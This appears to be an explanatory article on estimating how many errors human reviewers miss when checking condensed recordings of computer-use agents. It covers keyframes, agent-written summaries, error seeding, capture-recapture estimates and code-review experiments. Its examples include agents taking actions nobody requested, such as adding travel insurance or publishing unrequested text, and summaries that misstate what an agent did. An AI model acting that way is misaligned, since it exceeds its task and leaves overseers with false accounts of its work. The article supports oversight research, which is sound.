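# Measuring how many errors reviewers miss in condensed recordings of AI agents' work

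## What a condensed view of an agent recording is, and what its miss rate means

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its screen. It receives an image of the display, clicks, scrolls or types, then receives the next image, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in 2026, lists work with online forms, customer records and calendars among the tasks the model can do. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task, so reviewers still have a lot to check.

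Each run can leave a recording, made up of the screenshots in order and a log of the actions. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write it as a sequence (s0, a1, s1, a2, …, aT, sT), where each s is a screenshot and each a is an action. The number of steps, T, can be a handful for a simple form and hundreds for a longer job.

Carefully reviewing a full recording takes a long time. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, collected 850 recordings of people doing computer tasks to test AI judges (language models that inspect a recording and return a verdict). The recordings totaled 166 hours, or about twelve minutes each, and the contractor reported a little over three hours of review per recording, spread over several passes. That is too long for a routine task such as booking a plane ticket, so people shorten the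 recording first and review the short version.

### Three views of one session

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from Seattle to Boston on June 3. The agent picks June 13 in the calendar. At checkout it ticks a box for $29 travel insurance, which the user never mentioned. Then it pays, and the site displays a confirmation page.

The date is a wrong value, meaning a number, name, date or setting that differs from what the task required. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) uses "selection of a wrong value or entity" as one of its sixteen failure categories. In a real case from *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), an agent set the student filter and price sorting correctly but searched for apartments in Highland Park when the user had asked for Detroit.

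The insurance is an unintended step, an action the task did not call for. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that was asked only to compare shipping costs for a coolant sensor but also put the sensor in the shopping cart. Some websites make this kind of error easy. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of manipulative web design, describes add-ons that a site selects in advance and the user must deselect, and the test pages in *SusBench* (2025) include a preselected protection plan. If the insurance box was already ticked, the agent's error would be failing to untick it. The action log would not record that error, and only the screen image would show it.

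A reviewer can look at this session in three ways. The first is full footage, which is the whole recording. In commercial products, this is often a series of screenshots rather than video. For example, the session replay that Microsoft documents for its computer-use tool shows screenshots with navigation controls, next to a log of each action's type, coordinates and time. The full footage of this session contains both errors, among all the scrolling and page loading.

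Keyframes are a small set of screenshots that represent the whole recording. Software usually picks them by rule, and the rule affects what they leave out. The recorder in *Work2Skill* (2026), built to capture people's own computer work, takes frames around clicks, finished scrolls and window switches, up to a default limit of 64 per session. A single key press doesn't trigger a frame, and a pause in typing can trigger one only when the text has been submitted or has reached a minimum length. A short typed date may therefore not be captured unless a later click triggers a frame while the date is still on the screen.

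*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) uses another rule for recordings of phone agents. The rule keeps the first and last screenshots, then adds steps next to errors, the start of repeated loops, and changes in the type of action. One of the study's AI judges received only six frames per session. The rule seems sensible for finding out why an agent got stuck, but the Boston booking had no error message or loop, so nothing in the rule favours the frame showing June 13.

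The third view is an agent-labelled summary, a shortened account whose step descriptions come from the agent or another language model. For the booking, it might read "searched flights for the requested date, selected the cheapest fare, completed checkout." Every line is plausible, but the first is false. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with a food order that began as a pizza and grew to include garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held two.

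### Counting misses, false alarms and minutes

The miss rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer did not report. The false alarm rate is the share of correct sessions (or steps) that the reviewer reported as wrong. Review time runs from opening the view to giving the verdict and should include any time spent going back to the full footage.

The miss rate can change greatly depending on whether we count errors or sessions. The Boston session contains two errors. A reviewer who reports the date error but overlooks the insurance has missed one of two, a miss rate of 50%. If we count sessions instead, the miss rate is zero because the reviewer rejected the booking, even though the user may then fix the date and keep paying for the insurance. The false alarm rate also depends on the unit. One mistaken flag in a recording of 121 steps, the median length in *AgentHorizon*, affects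 under 1% of the steps but is enough to get an error-free session rejected.

Measuring a miss rate also requires deciding beforehand what counts as an error. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the simplest AI judge is instructed to decide by whether the agent achieved the primary objective. Under that rule alone, a booking with the right date but unwanted insurance would probably pass. The form for the study's human annotators has a separate field for side effects, which is safer.

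The reviewer also needs to see the original request, because a June 13 flight looks wrong only to someone who knows the user asked for another date. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction from one AI judge, it marked 98.9% of the recordings as successful, including failed ones.

### Why ordinary use hides the miss rate

Say a company's reviewers reported 12 agent errors last month. The reviewers missed 20% of the errors if the agents made 15, and 80% if the agents made 60. The company's records would look the same in both cases, because they include only the errors that someone noticed.

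People discover some missed errors later. A traveller who arrives at the airport on June 3 with a ticket for June 13 will find out, but a $29 charge on a card statement is much easier to overlook. Complaints are therefore a skewed sample of the errors reviewers missed. The evidence may also be gone by the time someone complains, because Microsoft keeps the detailed logs for seven days by default.

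Rosset and colleagues offer a glimpse of how much can stay hidden. They had outside annotators judge 106 recordings, first on their own and then again after seeing the verdict and reasoning of an AI verifier. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgments on whether the agent had succeeded. Of those 34 changes, 31 went from success to failure. One annotator recalled having trusted a search for the cheapest used Porsche because the filters were right, although a cheaper car was visible in the results. Without the second stage, all 31 would have stayed on the books as clean passes. (Some annotators may simply have deferred to the verifier, so 31 is not an exact count of misses. Nor does a second check reveal the errors that both checkers overlook.)

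Calculating a miss rate requires a reference standard, which is a record of the errors that are really there. Researchers who build the website themselves can produce one. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the site's database before and after a session and uses a language model to check that the intended change took place and nothing else did. This would reveal an added insurance policy. A customer of a real airline can't see the airline's database, so the alternative is for experimenters to plant errors whose number and location they already know.

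### Two ways to miss the same error

A reviewer can miss June 13 because the view never showed it, or because the view showed it and the reviewer's eye slid past. It pays to keep these apart, since the remedies differ. Three quantities are enough:

- c, the coverage: the share of errors for which the view shows enough evidence to detect them
- d1, the detection rate when the evidence is shown
- d0, the detection rate when it is not, from a guess or a vague suspicion

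The errors the reviewer catches are the shown ones caught plus the unshown ones caught, and the miss rate is whatever remains:

miss rate = 1 − [c × d1 + (1 − c) × d0]

Here is the formula at work. The numbers are invented, purely to show the arithmetic.

| View | c | d1 | d0 | Errors caught | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full footage | 1.0 | 0.6 | does not apply | 60% | 40% |
| Keyframes, weaker selection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 48% + 4% = 52% | 48% |
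| Keyframes, better selection | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 72% + 1% = 73% | 27% |

With full footage the evidence is always there, so every miss is a lapse of attention. The keyframes remove some of the evidence, but the reviewer has far fewer images to get through and catches more of what remains. With these invented values, the two views have the same miss rate when 0.1 + 0.7c = 0.6, at a coverage c of about 71%. Condensing reduces misses above that coverage and adds them below it.

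There is some evidence that both effects are real. Zhang and colleagues went through 96 web sessions step by step and found that only about a quarter of the steps held anything a person would need to verify the agent's answer. The rest were page loading, scrolling and abandoned searches. As for d1, complete evidence doesn't guarantee detection. Lù and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 all 195 steps of a session in which the agent published changelog text nobody had requested, and it judged the session a success. The judge was an AI rather than a human, but the failure is of the same kind.

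Coverage is hard to define precisely. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that cut 497 visited pages to 227 and kept 86.3% of the pages their annotators had marked as evidence. That figure is similar to c, but the annotators marked evidence that supported the agent's answer, which would not include something like a ticked insurance box. Coverage should also count only evidence that a reviewer could make out, because a condensed view can include a frame that is too small to read. For some of their AI judges, Lù and colleagues shrank each screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels, and a date in a small calendar may well be unreadable at that size.

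It will also differ between kinds of error. The wrong date probably appears on the calendar, the results page, the payment page and the confirmation, while the ticked box may appear on only one screen. Suppose keyframes cover 90% of wrong dates and 30% of ticked boxes, with d1 and d0 as in the table. The reviewer then misses 27% of the wrong dates and 69% of the ticked boxes. If the two kinds are equally common, the pooled miss rate is 48%, which is far from the rate for either kind.

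Lù and colleagues found a gap in that direction among AI judges. GPT-5.5, the strongest judge, correctly identified 78% of the sessions in which the agent failed at its main goal, but only 24% of those in which it reached the goal and also took a harmful extra action. The judge had to name the right type of failure, which is a stricter test than noticing that something was wrong.

A summary can mislead the reviewer, whereas a missing keyframe only leaves them without evidence. If the agent searched the wrong date but the summary reads "searched flights for the requested date", the reviewer has false evidence that the step was correct, which could push d0 below the level of a guess.

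### The reviewer who flags everything

A reviewer who reports every session as wrong has d1 = d0 = 1 and a miss rate of zero, whatever the view or its coverage. But the false alarm rate is then 100%, and the review is worthless. This is why Lù and colleagues average a judge's accuracy on good sessions with its accuracy on bad ones, so that a judge who always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

Their own results show that the miss rate alone can be misleading. In one test, an AI judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot missed 43% of the bad sessions and rejected 59% of the good ones. With the instruction and the action log but no screenshots, it missed 66% of the bad sessions and rejected 18% of the good ones. The screenshot led to fewer misses, but the judge's accuracy with it, averaged over good and bad sessions, was 49.1%, no better than a coin toss, compared with 57.7%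 with the log.

A stricter reviewer can shift the balance without any change in the view. Rosset and colleagues put a newer model into an existing AI verifier and left its instructions and its choice of screenshots alone. On one set of recordings, the share of failed sessions it passed fell from 45% to 10%, while the share of successful sessions it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. (The paper calls the first of these false positives and the second false negatives, because there a "positive" is a success.)

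When keyframes leave out the only sign of an error, the session looks just like a correct one, so the reviewer flags it only about as often as they flag correct sessions. The d0 of 0.1 in the table therefore implies a false alarm rate of around 10%. A more careful reviewer with a false alarm rate of 2% would have a d0 of about 0.02, and the miss rate for the weaker keyframes would rise from 48% to 51%, even though this reviewer would overlook no more of the errors visible on the screen.

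## How planted errors turn missed errors into an estimate

Software engineers faced the same problem in the early 1970s. A test team could count the bugs it had found in a program, but not the ones it had missed. In a 1972 report, Harlan Mills of IBM's Federal Systems Division proposed adding some bugs on purpose, keeping a list of them, and checking what share the testers found. Engineers call this fault seeding or error seeding.

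The method came from wildlife research. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits Mills with suggesting the method and compares it to a census of fish or animals. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist can release 100 marked fish, wait for them to mix with the others, and cast a net. If the net catches 10 marked fish and 40 unmarked ones, it has caught a tenth of the marked fish and probably about a tenth of the unmarked ones, so the lake holds around 400 unmarked fish.

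### Mills's estimator

For errors in recordings, the quantities are:

- S, the number of errors the experimenters plant
- s, the number of planted errors the reviewers find
- n, the number of natural errors the reviewers find
- N, the number of natural errors really there, which nobody knows

The reviewers find a share s/S of the planted errors. If natural errors are just as easy to find, the reviewers also find about s/S of those, so n/N = s/S. Solving for N gives the estimator:

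estimated N = n × S/s

Suppose experimenters plant 20 errors in a batch of agent recordings, and reviewers find 14 of them, or 70%. The reviewers also find 7 natural errors, meaning ones the agents made themselves. Those 7 should be about 70% of all the natural errors, so the estimated total is 7 × 20/14 = 10, of which the reviewers missed 3.

The company whose reviewers reported 12 errors last month could use the share of planted errors they find to estimate whether its agents made closer to 15 errors or 60.

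The miss rate for planted errors can be calculated from S and s alone. Here it is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Using it to estimate how many natural errors (the agents' own mistakes) reviewers missed depends on the planted errors being representative of the natural ones.

### When planted errors are easier to find

Seeded faults have to be representative of actual faults, according to Cameron's (2013) university course notes, *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*. Suppose reviewers find 70% of the planted errors but only 50% of the natural ones, perhaps because the planted errors are a bit too obvious. If there are 14 natural errors, the reviewers find 7. The counts are the same as before (20 errors planted, 14 of them found, and 7 natural errors found), so the estimate is still 10 natural errors. That is four too few, and the reviewers have missed 7 natural errors instead of the estimated 3.

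In general, if reviewers find a share p of planted errors and a share q of natural ones, the estimate is about q/p times the true number. Here that is 0.5/0.7, or 71%. Planting more errors reduces the random scatter in the estimate but doesn't correct this bias. With 2,000 planted errors and 1,400 found, the estimate would still be about 71% of the true number.

According to Briand, El Emam and colleagues in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), the software engineer John Musa and his co-authors argued that engineers struggle to imitate natural defects and that planted ones are much easier to find. This would make the estimate of natural errors too low. The estimate is too high when planted errors are harder to find than natural ones. For example, if there are 10 natural errors and reviewers find 7 of them but only 50% of the planted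 ones, the estimate is 14.

Planted errors don't all have to be equally hard, though, as long as they have the same mix of difficulties as the natural errors. The Air Force report gives the example of a program with 1,900 natural errors, of which 60% are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. A tester finds 40% of the easy errors, a sixth of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, for a total of 551. If the experimenters plant 100 errors in the same proportions, the tester finds 24 easy and 5 medium ones, 29 in all. The estimate is then 551 × 100/29 = 1,900, which is exactly right even though the tester found no hard errors. If all 100 planted errors had been easy, the tester would have found 40 of them and the estimate would have been about 1,380.

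However, the experimenters need to know the natural mix of errors in advance, including the share that hardly anyone finds. A study of keyframes could easily get this mix wrong. In the invented example from the previous section, reviewers with the weaker view caught 73% of wrong dates but only 31% of ticked boxes. If the two are equally common, reviewers catch 52 of every 100 natural errors. An experimenter who planted only wrong dates would divide 52 by 0.73 and estimate 71 errors, 29 too few.

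### Two reviewers and no planted errors

One way to avoid unrealistic planted errors is to have two reviewers look for the real ones. This works like a capture-recapture census, in which a biologist catches some of the fish already in the lake, marks them, puts them back and casts the net again. The second reviewer's search corresponds to the second catch. Briand and colleagues trace the use of this method in software to a 1973 report by S. L. Basin, who treated the defects found by one tester as the marked ones and checked how many of them a second tester also found.

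Suppose reviewer A reports 12 errors and reviewer B, working separately, reports 10. Six errors are on both lists. A therefore found 6 of B's 10 errors, or 60%. If A found 60% of all the errors, and that came to 12, there must be 20. The two reviewers found 16 different errors between them, so 4 remain. Written out, with n1 and n2 for the two reviewers' counts and m for the errors on both lists, this is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

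estimated total = n1 × n2/m

If the lists have no items in common, the formula divides by zero. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result: (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. In the example it gives 19.4.

Software inspectors, who read documents or code to look for defects, began using the method in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues. Estimating how many defects remain helps a team decide whether to inspect again. In an early test at Bell Labs, Eick and colleagues had no true count to compare the estimates with, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but that is weak evidence because they had missed the defects the estimates were supposed to count.

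The formula assumes that A's chance of finding an error is unrelated to B's. This fails when some errors are hard for everybody. Both reviewers find the easy errors, so their lists overlap a lot, which lowers the estimate. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured the effect by simulation. Each simulated document had 30 defects, and each of two equally skilled inspectors had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. Across 1,000 simulated inspections for each mix of easy and hard defects, the median estimate was 3% too low when all the defects were easy, 30% too low when 10 were hard, and 57% too low when 20 were hard.

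Real inspections have the same problem. Briand and colleagues used data from software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who had inspected requirements documents with known defects. The median estimates were generally too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the models was accurate enough. With four or five, a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates and proposes correcting them with a factor based on experience.

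A low estimate can still lead to the right decision. El Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a team that wants to find at least 57% of defects and has found 20 out of 30. If a model estimates the total at 24, the estimate is 20% too low, but the team is still right to move on because it has found more than 57% of either total.

Condensed views make this problem worse because they can omit the evidence for an error. Suppose there are 100 errors and the keyframes show the evidence for 60 of them. Two reviewers look at the same frames, and each catches 80% of the errors shown, or 48. If they catch errors independently, about 38 of these will be the same (0.8 × 0.8 × 60 = 38.4). The formula then estimates a total of 48 × 48/38.4 = 60 errors, which excludes the 40 outside the frames. Each reviewer appears to miss 20% of the errors but actually misses 52%, ignoring lucky guesses.

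Adding more reviewers who see the same frames won't recover those 40 errors. Giving one reviewer the full footage might, as long as the errors visible in the keyframes aren't also the easiest to spot in the footage. They may well be, since a wrong date that appears on four screens is more likely both to land in a keyframe and to be noticed. Planted errors avoid this problem because the experimenters know about all of them, whether or not the frames show them, and this is a strong reason to take the trouble of planting them.

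### Do artificial faults behave like real ones?

Software researchers have studied this question for years, mostly with mutants. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small, automatically made change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. Researchers run a set of automatic checks, called a test suite, on the mutants and count how many it catches. If mutants resemble real faults, a suite that catches many mutants should also catch many real faults.

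Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real and hand-planted faults in eight C programs. They made the mutants by changing a constant, swapping an operator, reversing a condition or deleting a statement. Space, a European Space Agency program of about 5,900 lines, was the largest and had 38 real faults that people had found during testing and use. The other seven programs had 137 to 513 lines each and contained faults that ten people had planted by hand and tried to make realistic. For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests and compared the share of mutants each suite caught with the share of real or hand-planted faults it caught.

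The mutants behaved much like the real faults, while the hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than the real ones, which is the opposite of Musa's complaint. Perhaps people who set out to plant realistic faults avoid the obvious ones. But all the real faults came from Space and all the hand-planted ones came from the seven small programs, so the study never compared the two kinds within one program. It compared each kind with mutants instead, and some of the difference may come from the programs.

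In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used far more real faults. They began with 1,179 candidate bug fixes from the histories of five open-source Java programs. They discarded those that wouldn't compile or whose fault they couldn't reproduce, separated the fixes from unrelated changes, and were left with 357 real faults. They also generated 230,000 mutants.

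Just and colleagues mainly tested for coupling. A real fault counts as coupled to a set of mutants if a test that detects all those mutants also detects the real fault. They built pairs of test suites that differed only by the test that exposed the real fault, and found coupling for 73% of the faults. Suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests ran. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) gives the full classification, obtained from Just's team: 262 coupled faults, 32 that would have needed a new or stronger kind of mutation, and 63 with no coupling at all, which means mutants could not stand in for more than one in six of the real faults.

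Later results are mixed. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), which drew on almost 15 million mutants, found that they were coupled with real high-priority faults. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) is less encouraging. It compared 32,002 mutants of 31 types with 144 real faults and graded how strongly they were coupled. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and 51% of the real faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. Strong coupling is a stricter standard than the one Just and colleagues used, so the 51% doesn't contradict their 73%. The results do suggest that most changes made by rule are poor imitations of real faults, and that the choice of what to plant matters a lot.

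Mutants also differ from real faults in size. A mutant changes one place in the code, but *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites two studies of real faults in which more than 70% and more than 50%, respectively, involved more than two places. The paper proposes combining several small changes into one fault. An agent's error can also spread to several places, as the June 13 date does from screen to screen.

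Findings about one kind of system also may not hold for another. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) accepts the evidence that mutants are coupled to real faults in ordinary software, but says it is unclear whether mutants faithfully resemble real faults in deep learning systems.

A bigger difference between these studies and agent recordings is that a computer ran the tests in all of the studies, while people review the recordings. A person can get bored by the ninetieth screenshot, or notice that a date is in a slightly different font because someone edited the image. The software results make it reasonable to hope that well-chosen artificial errors can stand in for real ones, but they don't show how much easier or harder a planted insurance box error is for a person to spot than a real one.

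Researchers have to measure that with people. They could take sessions on websites they control, where the database check that Awadallah and colleagues used reveals the agents' own errors. They could then plant further errors in the same batch and give all of it to the same reviewers, which would measure p and q directly. If p were 70% and q 50%, multiplying the earlier estimate of 10 by 0.7/0.5 would give the correct figure of 14. The correction would hold only for similar agents, tasks and views, and the batch would need to contain enough of the agents' own errors to estimate q precisely.

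### How far to trust one measured miss rate

Even when planted errors are perfectly realistic, the measured miss rate depends partly on chance. Reviewers who miss 6 of 20 planted errors have a measured miss rate of 30%, but they might miss 4 or 9 of the next 20. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true miss rates that fit the result. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

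The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. It keeps every possible true rate r for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of r, where the standard error is the square root of r(1 − r)/k and k is the number of planted errors. For an observed rate x, the two ends of the interval are:

[x + z²/(2k) ± z × √(x(1 − x)/k + z²/(4k²))] / (1 + z²/k), with z = 1.96

With x = 0.3 and k = 20, the interval runs from 14.5% to 51.9%. The "exact" interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the rate at which 6 or more misses would happen 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 6 or fewer would. It runs from 11.9% to 54.3%, which is slightly wider because the method guarantees at least 95% coverage. By either method, the reviewers could be missing anywhere from about one in seven errors to half of them.

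Uncertainty in the miss rate makes the estimate of natural errors uncertain too. If the true miss rate is 14.5%, the 7 natural errors found imply a total of about 8, and if it is 51.9%, they imply between 14 and 15. That range already includes the 14 from the example of unrealistic planted errors, even though it leaves out the role of chance in finding exactly 7. With only 20 planted errors, chance alone can distort the estimate as much as the bias in that example.

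Capture-recapture estimates can be even less reliable. In an example from the Air Force report, two testers find 25 bugs each, and 4 of those bugs are found by both. The estimated total is 156 bugs, with a 90% interval from 88 to 328. If both testers had found 7 of the same bugs instead of 4, the estimate would fall to 89.

Planting more errors narrows the interval, but slowly. With 60 misses in 200 planted errors, the Wilson interval is 24% to 37%, about a third as wide as with 20. Comparing two views takes larger samples than measuring one. These formulas also treat every planted error as an independent trial. If one reviewer judges all 20 in an afternoon and is tired throughout, the results are not independent, and the true uncertainty about reviewers in general is greater.

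The estimate needs an interval too when reviewers miss none of the planted errors. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of no misses in 30 planted errors is (1 − r)^30. This chance falls to 5% when r is 9.5%, so the result rules out higher miss rates at the 95% level. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/k after no misses in k planted errors, which gives 10% here. To lower the limit to 1%, reviewers would have to find about 300 planted errors without missing any.

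## Code review experiments with planted defects

When a programmer changes a piece of software, a second programmer usually reads the change before it is accepted, which is called code review. Checking a recording of an agent's work is much like this, because the reviewer also looks for mistakes in someone else's work without knowing whether there are any. Software researchers have tested whether the way they present a change affects how many mistakes reviewers catch. They plant known defects in a change, show it to different groups in different forms, and count how many defects each group finds.

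Records of ordinary code reviews can't show what share of defects reviewers miss. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, searched 404,878 reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, and identified 516 that caught a security defect and 374 that missed one. The missed cases make up 42% of these 890 reviews, but that figure isn't a miss rate, because they could include a missed defect only if someone discovered it later, and they collected the caught ones through a separate keyword search. They also found that more experienced reviewers were more likely to miss a vulnerability. Experience may make people careless, or experienced reviewers may get the hardest changes. Giving every reviewer the same change rules out the second explanation.

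### The same files in a different order

Code review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) looked at 219,476 proposed changes to 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. This held after they allowed for the lines added and deleted in each file and for whether it was a test file. The later files might still have had fewer problems, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

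The researchers wrote a change of five short Java files and planted one defect in each of two files. In one file, the documentation specified a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. They called this the corner case defect. The other file calculated shipping costs by country. They removed the "break" instruction that should have ended the entry for the UK, so the program continued into the default entry and doubled the cost.

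One group saw the corner case file first and the missing break file last, and the other group saw them in the reverse order. The researchers renamed the files so that both orders were alphabetical and nothing looked odd. The two defective files were almost equally long (46 and 44 lines), and neither referred to the other, because a reference could have sent a reviewer straight from the first file to the last.

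The invitation didn't state the experiment's aim, and the instructions asked participants to review the code as they normally would, without mentioning the defects, the two groups or the measurements. The researchers revealed the defects only after each participant had finished. They asked about file position on a later page so that the question couldn't influence earlier answers. A comment counted as a detection only if it was close to the defect and described it clearly.

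Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, 106 ended up in the analysis.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Moving the corner case from first to last raised its miss rate from 39% to 64%, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.011). In the paper, this appears as 64% lower odds of finding the defect, which does not mean 64% fewer detections. The odds fell from 1.55 (34 found, 22 missed) to 0.56 (18 found, 32 missed).

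For the missing break, the difference was 9 percentage points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.346). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers can recognise a missing break as a familiar pattern, whereas the corner case requires comparing the code with its documentation. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that position matters for only one of the defects. The 95% interval for the missing break, calculated from the counts, runs from 10 points in favour of the last position to 28 points in favour of the first, so the effect could be as large as the 25 points found for the corner case.

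The software also logged which files were on screen. The first file was visible for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09, or 29% less. Everyone had access to all the code, so coverage was complete in both groups, and the difference was in d1, the detection rate when the evidence is available. Of the 106 reviewers, 77 rejected the idea that position had affected whether they found the corner case. That is a good reason to count misses instead of asking people which view is easier to check.

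Order doesn't always have a measurable effect. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, review one small change and two large ones from the text editor jEdit. The changes contained 3, 9 and 10 defects. Three of those in the large changes were the original programmers' mistakes, and the researchers planted the others. They compared orders that kept related code together with orders that scattered it. Each participant reviewed the two large changes in two different orders, and the researchers rotated the combinations so that a fast reviewer or an easy change couldn't favour one order. The results favoured the orders that kept related code together, but the difference in defects found per hour was not statistically significant. The study also had fewer participants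 than the researchers had calculated they needed.

Reviewers found a larger share of the defects in the small change. This is encouraging for condensed views, but they always reviewed that change first, when they were freshest. Baum and colleagues also tested working memory by asking people to remember letters while doing sums. Those with better working memory tended to find more of the defects that required combining information from separate parts of the code, but working memory made almost no difference for the other defects. It may also matter for catching a wrong flight date, since the reviewer has to remember "June 3" until the calendar appears.

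### Starting from a machine's review

An agent-labelled summary gives reviewers an account of the work before they have formed their own. The nearest equivalent in code review is a review written by a machine. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 experienced developers. They planted 48 issues in six small programs, each written in both Java and Python. These included duplicated code, documentation that didn't match the program, and faulty logic. They avoided bugs that would make a program crash, because those would be too easy to find. The 72 reviews fell equally into three conditions:

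- The reviewer started from nothing.
- The reviewer started from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4) and could delete, edit or add comments.
- The reviewer started from a review that identified every planted issue. The researchers wrote it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants that a machine had produced it.

ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average. Reviewers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as reviewers who started without one. The reviewers with ChatGPT's reviews would have reached 71% if they had kept all the issues it identified and found half of the rest.

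Reviewers who started from scratch commented on 484 different lines of code, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the second group concentrated on the places ChatGPT had pointed out. They are probably right, but comments don't fully show where people looked. Reviewers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points on average, and two people who keep the same points will comment on the same lines even if both have read the whole program.

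The ChatGPT group also reported more issues per review, 11.8 on average against 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found 1.8, and the other issues from ChatGPT 1.6. In one case ChatGPT suggested adding comments to a method that was already easy to follow. In another it missed that a program converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. The planted issues showed a lack of progress on serious problems, whereas a count of comments alone would have made ChatGPT look like a big help.

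ChatGPT didn't save time either. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes from scratch, 56 minutes with ChatGPT's review and 57 minutes with the complete review, which listed every planted issue. These differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as faulty, so the slowdown may not be real. But even the complete review saved no time, probably because people still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

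*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* cites this experiment as showing that a machine-written starting point is counterproductive.

The 2026 paper claims more than the results support. Reviewers with ChatGPT's help found the same share of planted issues as those without it, but the study was so small that its statistical model is compatible with the help doing anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026, which would presumably identify more than 42%.

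In the third condition, reviewers usually kept every issue on the complete list, but this doesn't show how carefully people check a better machine's output. The list was always right, so a reviewer who checked each item carefully and one who accepted everything would have handed in the same review. Researchers would have to put mistakes in the list to tell them apart.

An earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, which Fregnan and colleagues summarise, found a more helpful effect. Its 85 participants reviewed code with or without an existing comment about a bug. The comment reminded people to look for a kind of bug they usually ignored. It didn't make them overlook other kinds, although the researchers had expected it to. A summary of an agent's session is less likely to help in this way, because it mostly lists steps that supposedly went well, such as "Searched flights for the requested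 date", and so gives readers no reason to check details like the date.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

Instructions can matter even more than presentation. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that registered website users. The code had two planted vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break. The recruitment messages left out the study's real aim.

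One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of those three also received a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen to suit the code.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
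| Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Focus on security, 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Focus on security, 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

A short instruction cut the miss rate for the logged password from 97% to 54%. The checklists added no significant improvement, even though they included items on both vulnerabilities. A miss rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the view. If researchers told only the keyframe group, and not the full footage group, to watch for unwanted purchases, the instruction could easily affect the miss rates more than any difference between the views.

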